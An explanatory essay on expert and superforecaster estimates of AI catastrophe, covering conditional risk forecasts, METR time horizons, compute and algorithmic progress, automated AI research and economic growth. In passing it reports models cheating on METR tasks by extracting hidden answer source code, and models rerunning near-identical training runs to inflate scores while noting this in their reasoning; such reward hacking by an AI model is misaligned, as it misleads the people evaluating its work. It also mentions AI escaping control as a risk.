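
| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

Rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold over the longer periods. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said this was because policy and society would have less time to adapt.

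But lack of time can't be the whole reason. Of the ten percentage points of risk the experts assign under rapid progress, only one falls before 2030, and half fall after 2050. By then people would have lived for twenty years with AI as good as the best humans at almost everything. If the danger came only from being unprepared, we would expect more of it to come early. The experts presumably also think that a world with such capabilities by 2030 will have much stronger AI later, or that more years with dangerous technology mean more chances for something to go wrong.

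The scenarios specify what happens only up to 2030, so a forecaster who assumes slow progress until then may still expect AI to overtake people in 2045. The 2% for 2100 in the slow column includes that possibility. The fivefold ratio therefore probably understates the difference between AI that arrives soon and AI that never arrives. This would also explain why the ratio is largest for 2030, the only date that leaves no time for progress to speed up after a slow start.

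The pace of AI progress matters less for more familiar kinds of harm. The experts expected the FBI to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, under rapid progress.

Nearly all of the catastrophic risk added by rapid progress comes from AI. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed 67% of that risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Combining these shares with the medians for AI puts the risk from everything else at about five percentage points in both scenarios. This estimate is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but the experts don't appear to think rapid progress would do much to prevent nuclear wars or natural pandemics.

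### A fivefold effect and a 170-fold gap

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the median estimate was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among skeptics, a ratio of about 170 to 1. LEAP's results allow a rough test of how much of such a gap the pace of AI progress could explain.

If everyone shared the median expert's conditional forecasts for 2100 and disagreed only about speed, someone certain of slow progress would forecast 2% and someone certain of rapid progress would forecast 10%. This factor of five is the largest gap that disagreement about speed could produce, and on a logarithmic scale it covers 31% of the distance between the skeptics and the concerned group. Less certain people would differ by less. If one person thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and another thinks it is 60% likely, with slow progress as the only alternative, their forecasts are 3.6% and 6.8%, which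 covers 12% of the distance on the same scale.

The comparison mixes different outcomes and different people. The 2023 groups were forecasting existential catastrophe, whereas LEAP asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. A closer match is the 2023 question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, on which the medians were 1% and 32%. A factor of five covers 46% of that gap, again only if both sides are certain. LEAP's median also may not reflect what either 2023 group believes, since the concerned participants might think that speed multiplies the risk by ten, and some skeptics might think that it makes no difference. Still, for speed to account for most of the disagreement, its effect on risk would have to be far stronger than LEAP's experts think.

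AI models have also made such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that collects new risk forecasts from four leading models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models also predict the best score any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of benchmark performance. On September 10, 2026, their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a top score of 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

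Each model then forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 on the assumption that the score would equal the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast, a level it gave the score a one-in-four chance of exceeding. This raised the catastrophe forecasts by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Applying that factor to the models' median forecast of 0.47% gives about 0.67%.

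The comparable factor for LEAP's experts is 3.3, from 0.3% with no assumption to 1% under rapid progress. It is larger at least partly because the experts had to imagine something much more extreme: AI equaling the best humans within four and a half years, rather than a slightly better benchmark score in six months. Both results link faster progress to more risk, but the models' answers are weak independent support because the models can read human forecasts and arguments about speed before they answer.

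### How likely is rapid progress?

Working out how much of the experts' overall 5% risk comes from rapid progress requires both the probability of rapid progress and the risk if it happens. Murphy and colleagues seemed to provide that probability in November 2025, when they reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

The survey asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Their answers are therefore predicted vote shares rather than probabilities that each scenario will occur. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

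The blogger titotal, who analyzed the error on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Someone who predicts the vote has to consider how the panel would vote in each possible future:

Expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

A panelist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely might expect 85% of members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. This average is the best answer if forecasts are scored by squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 20% because the panelist thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. LEAP used squared errors, according to titotal.

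The same formula also gives the probability of rapid progress implied by a panelist's answer. If this panelist had answered 23%, the implied probability would be only about 5%. If they had expected the panel to judge more accurately, for example with 95% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, the same answer would imply a probability of 20%. The published figure could therefore reflect quite different beliefs, and in both examples the panelist's probability of rapid progress is lower than that figure.

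Panelists may not all have answered the same question, so nobody can correct their forecasts afterward. The question ran to three and a half pages with the scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster admitted reading it as a simple request for a probability.

The institute corrected the text, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists, but defended the format. It argued that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote produces a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what the expert thinks others will conclude. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable but wanted LEAP to ask for the plain probability as well. This seems right, since most readers wanted to know the plain probability and the law of total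 probability requires it.

Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. It doesn't affect the conditional risk forecasts, because those assume a scenario, but it does affect any estimate of how much each scenario contributes to the overall risk. The experts' answers are compatible with rapid progress being 23% likely or 5% likely. In the first case, it contributes about 2.3 of the 5 percentage points of risk for 2100, and in the second, half a point.

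The critic who first noticed the error also complained that even the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that a reliable household robot would arrive in mid-2032, a year and a half after the scenario's deadline. People who expected slower progress than that scenario had no option to choose, and reading the three descriptions may have raised everyone's idea of what was normal. The complaint is plausible for robots, but the slow scenario now looks modest for software, judging by the best-known measure of AI progress.

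### Time horizons

That measure comes from METR, the evaluation organization in the 2023 project's question about dangerous capabilities. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

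P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and if b is 1, it is a quarter as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

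The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year, so it grew a little under fourfold annually.

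These figures surprised even people who follow the measurements closely. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

The exact values are uncertain, mainly because METR had few long tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. In June, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes.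 In one case, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. METR treats the human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few people and others are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled people did the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

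A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI systems at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means part of the early growth on the chart was easier to achieve than it looked, and the recent growth is more impressive by comparison.

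The bigger uncertainty for a forecast of catastrophe is how well these tasks represent other work. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

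*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. But even if the ratios are three times too high, an extrapolated horizon of one working week would correspond to a few hours of real research work.

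Two people can therefore accept every number on METR's chart and still disagree about how fast AI is advancing. One thinks AI systems will develop good judgment once they can complete long enough tasks. The other thinks judgment is a separate skill that the usual training methods improve slowly, because nobody can automatically check whether a judgment is right.

### Do the camps still disagree about speed?

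In 2022, by Peter McCluskey's account, many superforecasters suspected that progress in AI was mostly hype. LEAP's superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than its experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, which asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. (The public said 2037.)

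Both dates may well be too late. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the two groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours around October 2026. At two doublings a year, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

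LEAP also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as employing a human. The median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

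These dates are less firm than they sound, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100 (strictly, that most panelists will agree that it has arrived). Both groups thought this about 80% likely. Without the assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 drops from 50% to 40% (80% of 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Individual experts were also very unsure. Given that AGI arrives this century, their median forecasts put a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

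Superforecasters expect AGI to arrive 19 years after AI can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. If AI's time horizon doubled twice a year, it would grow from eight hours to about 250 million years in that period. Superforecasters must expect the trend to break, or think that most professional work depends on things METR's tasks don't test. So a superforecaster and an AI safety researcher who agree about next year's time horizons may still disagree strongly about how soon AI could do anything dangerous.

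Both groups have raised their expectations since 2025, and the superforecasters have raised theirs more. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The scale measures impact rather than speed, but the two are closely related when the date is fixed at 2040.

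LEAP's panel and the heads of the leading AI companies still disagree widely about speed. Murphy and colleagues note that company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a prediction most of the panel's experts rejected. LEAP hasn't surveyed the 22 people from the 2023 collaboration as a group, so their current views on speed are unknown. In 2023, both sides of that collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100. They differed sharply on whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities by 2030, but for a typical pair from opposite sides, this difference explained little of the gap between their risk estimates.

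This evidence doesn't settle whether people who expect faster progress give higher estimates of risk. LEAP's conditional forecasts show how speed affects an individual's estimate, but the pattern across people can be different. For example, an enthusiast might expect AGI in 2030 and a worrier in 2060, while both think that rapid progress would double the risk. If the enthusiast starts from 0.1% and the worrier from 5%, the one who expects AGI sooner still has a much lower risk estimate. Testing for such a pattern would require comparing each person's AGI date with their risk estimate, but the institute's summaries of the two surveys report only group results.

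The group results show little sign that expecting faster progress makes people more pessimistic. LEAP's superforecasters give slightly earlier dates for AI progress than its experts do, and they are also more hopeful. About 70% of them think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts, though they also consider a smaller AI disaster more likely. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was less than a fifth of the AI experts'. If LEAP's superforecasters still give much lower estimates of catastrophe than its experts, the reason can no longer be that they expect slower progress.

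## Computing power, algorithms and automated research

Many forecasts of AI progress start from its inputs: company spending on training, the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms, training data, and the work of researchers. Growth in these inputs compounds, so modest disagreements about each one can lead to enormous disagreements about what AI will be able to do in a few years. If estimates of catastrophe also depended on these beliefs, forecasters could settle part of the dispute over risk by studying chip prices and data centers.

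### Effective compute

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The number of operations a company can afford is its training budget divided by the price per operation. If spending triples in a year while the price falls by a quarter, training compute grows fourfold (3 / 0.75).

Better algorithms get more out of each operation. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation is worth as much as doubling the computation. Effective compute combines these inputs:

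Effective compute = (spending / price of an operation) × algorithmic efficiency

Data and research labor contribute to AI progress mostly by improving efficiency. Researchers find better methods, and better data lets a model reach the same performance with fewer operations.

Here is how two forecasters' views of the inputs might compound:

| Growth in | Fast forecaster, per year | Slow forecaster, per year | Fast, after four years | Slow, after four years |
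|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 256-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 3-fold | 1,296-fold | 81-fold |
| Effective compute | 24-fold | 4.2-fold | 332,000-fold | 311-fold |

After four years, their forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Of the four yearly rates behind this result, only the sixfold growth in efficiency is an estimate, and the other three are invented. That estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used results from many benchmarks to place AI models on a single scale of capability.

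On many tests, each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a roughly similar improvement. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. The fast forecaster expects about five and a half tenfold increases in four years, and the slow one expects two and a half. Nobody can be sure that scaling laws will continue to hold. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some teams argued they might hold, while others argued they might fail and further progress would then need new breakthroughs.

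### From inputs to a date

To turn a forecast of effective compute into a date for powerful AI, a forecaster must decide how much is enough. Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate this in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how much computation it would take, with the algorithms available in 2020, to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

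The lowest of Cotra's six anchors was the computation in a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest anchor was the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Of the other four, three started from an artificial neural network comparable to the brain, and one from the size of the human genome. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility to get a probability for each possible computing requirement.

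The model then projected how much developers would spend, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. It treated the probability of transformative AI by 2040, for example, as the probability that somebody could afford enough computation by then. Cotra first put the median date at around 2050, then moved it to around 2040 in 2022.

The amount of compute that transformative AI requires matters as much as the growth rates. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times the lifetime anchor. Effective compute would take 12 years to grow by that factor at 24-fold growth a year, and 27 years at 4.2-fold growth. Two people who agree about growth but use different anchors could therefore expect transformative AI more than a decade apart.

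Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that we can learn little from the brain's computation about how much an artificial design will need, because engineers and evolution solve problems so differently. But the assumption about algorithms has probably turned out to be the least accurate. Cotra's model had the required computation halving roughly every two or three years, so efficiency would grow 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that it grows about sixfold a year.

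### Where the recent gains came from

Companies have spent enormous sums on computing power, but recent progress seems to owe more to algorithms, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If those estimates also overstated how fast compute was growing, outside researchers will have underestimated how much algorithms contributed to the models' improvement.

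Some of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

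That is far below sixfold, perhaps partly because the experiments were small. The largest used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. The experiments also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later training that has produced many recent gains. Patel and Han point out that research on model design has mainly made larger training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot detect. They also suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

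How much an algorithm improves efficiency can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A single yearly rate of efficiency improvement, such as the sixfold or threefold rate in the table, does not show this variation. A forecaster who expects training runs to stop growing should therefore expect some of the efficiency gains to shrink.

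### Can AI speed up its own development?

The largest disagreement about inputs concerns research labor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says this isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between observers of the field who expect full automation and those who see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

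The case for a sudden acceleration rests on a feedback loop. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Each time they double the efficiency of their own software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas run out, so each doubling takes more work than the last, and whether progress accelerates depends on how much more.

In an invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months and the workforce doubles each time. If each further doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9. The times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit within 40 months, so something outside the example has to stop the process. If each doubling takes four times as much work, the second takes two years, the third takes four, and progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is twice as much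 work, at which every doubling takes 12 months.

One common objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers with no spare chips can't find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how labor and computing power combine:

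Rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress speeds up about 3.5 times if labor grows tenfold and compute stays the same, and ten times if both grow tenfold. The formula is fairly favorable to the feedback loop, because under it enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If research instead needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, extra labor without more compute achieves nothing. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

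The scale-dependent algorithms in Davidson's example also weaken the loop. Companies found these algorithms while their training runs were growing, and the algorithms would help less if the number of chips stayed fixed. But Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months at their current scale, so little of the measured progress would come from larger training runs. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

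Human work could also be a bottleneck. A comment on Thomas Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers gives an example. If half of the work was never coding, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the output. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, which could help identify these bottlenecks.

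### Evidence from the laboratories

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They also measure the share of work Claude leads rather than the speed of research, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without getting results any sooner.

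METR tried to measure the effect on results by having a small team study internal data from Anthropic and interview about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

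The doubling is quite uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

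Even if Anthropic did double its pace, AI may not be the main reason. Tadepalli points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. On this view the feedback loop is real, but companies must keep buying chips to sustain it, and governments could slow it by restricting research compute.

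The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests an explanation without a feedback loop. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are further trained to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps only because Anthropic adopted the same training method later. METR partly allows for this, saying that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration happened once at each company and gives no reason to expect another.

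In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how well they predict unfamiliar text before any training in reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Reasoning training can't directly account for this, because it happens after the loss is measured. Larger training runs, better data and research by AI are all possible causes, but the loss alone doesn't show which were responsible. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been different.

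AI systems look less impressive as researchers when they are tested on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, which human researchers developed, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

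GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older methods. Fable 5's technique made no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both identified in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did best, but it still couldn't match the original paper's result, even though it had apparently memorized the paper. Having the right idea was not enough, so carrying out research is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with ideas.

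This was a single technique, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. These failures are consistent with METR's findings, because AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the questions and check the answers. The feedback loop becomes much stronger only if AI can do those jobs too.

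LEAP's panelists considered automated research in a survey from November and December 2025, before most of this evidence appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard coding problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The score is noisy because it represents five of 15 problems, and four earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Panelists also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

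### Do beliefs about inputs change estimates of risk?

Experts and superforecasters barely disagree about the physical inputs, so their views on these can explain little of the gap in their risk estimates. The world's largest data centers had 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster predicted 86, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These forecasts imply growth of 17% and 16% a year. Panelists who gave similar numbers often had opposite reasons. Some saw a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in huge revenues.

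The 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of training costs and hardware prices as well as forecasts of risk, but the tournament itself included no conditional forecasts of extinction. A survey afterward came closer, by asking participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100:

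| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

If everyone accepted a forecast of chips and algorithms that made AGI by 2070 certain, the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts would fall only from about nine to six, judging by these medians. That would remove roughly 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but in percentage points the gap would almost triple. The comparison is rough, because fewer than 25 AI experts answered and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, it suggests that most of the dispute would remain even if forecasters agreed about chips and algorithms.

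The 2023 collaboration supports the same conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Training budgets and chip prices are less directly connected to harm than capabilities are, so they would presumably be even weaker cruxes. The evidence that they affect risk estimates is indirect. Faster growth in inputs should bring faster progress, and LEAP's experts give a risk for 2100 that is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. However, LEAP's scenarios don't specify how much computation or research that progress took.

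Automated research is more clearly connected to risk than the other inputs because it could make progress sudden. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that AI might improve itself so quickly that people would get only a few attempts at alignment and struggle to stay in control. But people who agree that AI has accelerated research can still disagree about how dangerous it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's assessment of the acceleration and concluded that full self-improvement might be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone. Both could be right, since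 METR was judging existing models and Mowshowitz future ones, but a skeptic could accept METR's estimate of the acceleration and still reject Mowshowitz's conclusion.

AI risk might depend on what drives progress, even when the speed of progress is the same. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which are hard to hide. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figures are a problem for these plans, because if better algorithms let developers build frontier models with less than 10^26 operations, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more computing power. A forecaster who expects most progress to come from algorithms therefore has a reason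 to put the risk higher than one who expects equally fast progress from larger data centers.

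## Economic effects of AI

Forecasters who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about what it will do to the economy. Some think the world economy could start doubling every few years, while others expect growth to stay close to its present rate. Growth gets a lot of attention in debates about AI risk because governments measure it regularly and a big enough jump would be hard to explain without very powerful AI.

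A prediction of very fast growth combines three claims: AI becomes able to do most valuable work, businesses use it for most of that work, and output then grows far faster than before. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming any earlier claims hold, gives very fast growth a 12.5% chance.

Economists expect a wide gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked them what share of Americans' working hours would involve help from generative AI. The estimate for 2024 was 3.35%. The median economist predicted 10.1% for 2030, and only 24.2% even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by then.

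An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing 15% a year doubles in five. The number of human workers can't grow by 15% a year, so a world economy growing that fast would almost certainly need machines that do workers' jobs. Forecasters therefore treat very fast growth as a sign of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

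AI could be dangerous without making the economy grow. It could help somebody make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, before many businesses had adopted it. Vincent (an alias), a concerned participant in the 2023 collaboration, suspected that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common, but that businesses would adopt AI so slowly that growth might stay gradual even as very dangerous capabilities approached. If so, ordinary growth would be poor evidence that AI isn't powerful, even though fast growth would be good evidence that it is.

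### The case for explosive growth

Economists often describe output as a combination of technology, labor and capital, which includes machines and buildings. In a common textbook version,

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3)

If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output rises by only 26%, because each worker soon has more equipment than they can use well. Doubling both doubles output. Investors can add machines but not workers, so a shortage of labor limits growth.

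AI that could fully replace workers would remove this limit. Money spent on chips and robots would add to the workforce as well as to the stock of machines, so investors could accumulate labor just as they accumulate capital. Growth would then depend on how much the economy reinvested:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

In an invented example, an economy reinvests a quarter of its output, each dollar of capital produces 80 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy grows by 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 15% a year without any improvement in technology. Growth depends heavily on how productive the capital is, and would be only 5% if each dollar produced 40 cents.

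If AI also does research, each dollar of capital produces more every year and the growth rate keeps rising. Karger and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models in which this happens. In a later model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

Xander, another concerned participant in the 2023 collaboration, made a historical version of this argument. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which produced more resources, which supported more people. This loop weakened in the 1960s, when economic growth stopped bringing faster population growth. Digital workers could restart it, and a company can build a data center in much less time than the 20 or so years it takes to raise a person.

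Even people who take this argument seriously are unsure of its conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu, who collected the arguments for explosive growth in a 2024 paper, put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly even if we develop AI that can broadly replace human labor. They thought regulation, physical limits or problems with alignment might prevent it.

### The case for bottlenecks

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in 2024, using a simple multiplication:

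gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

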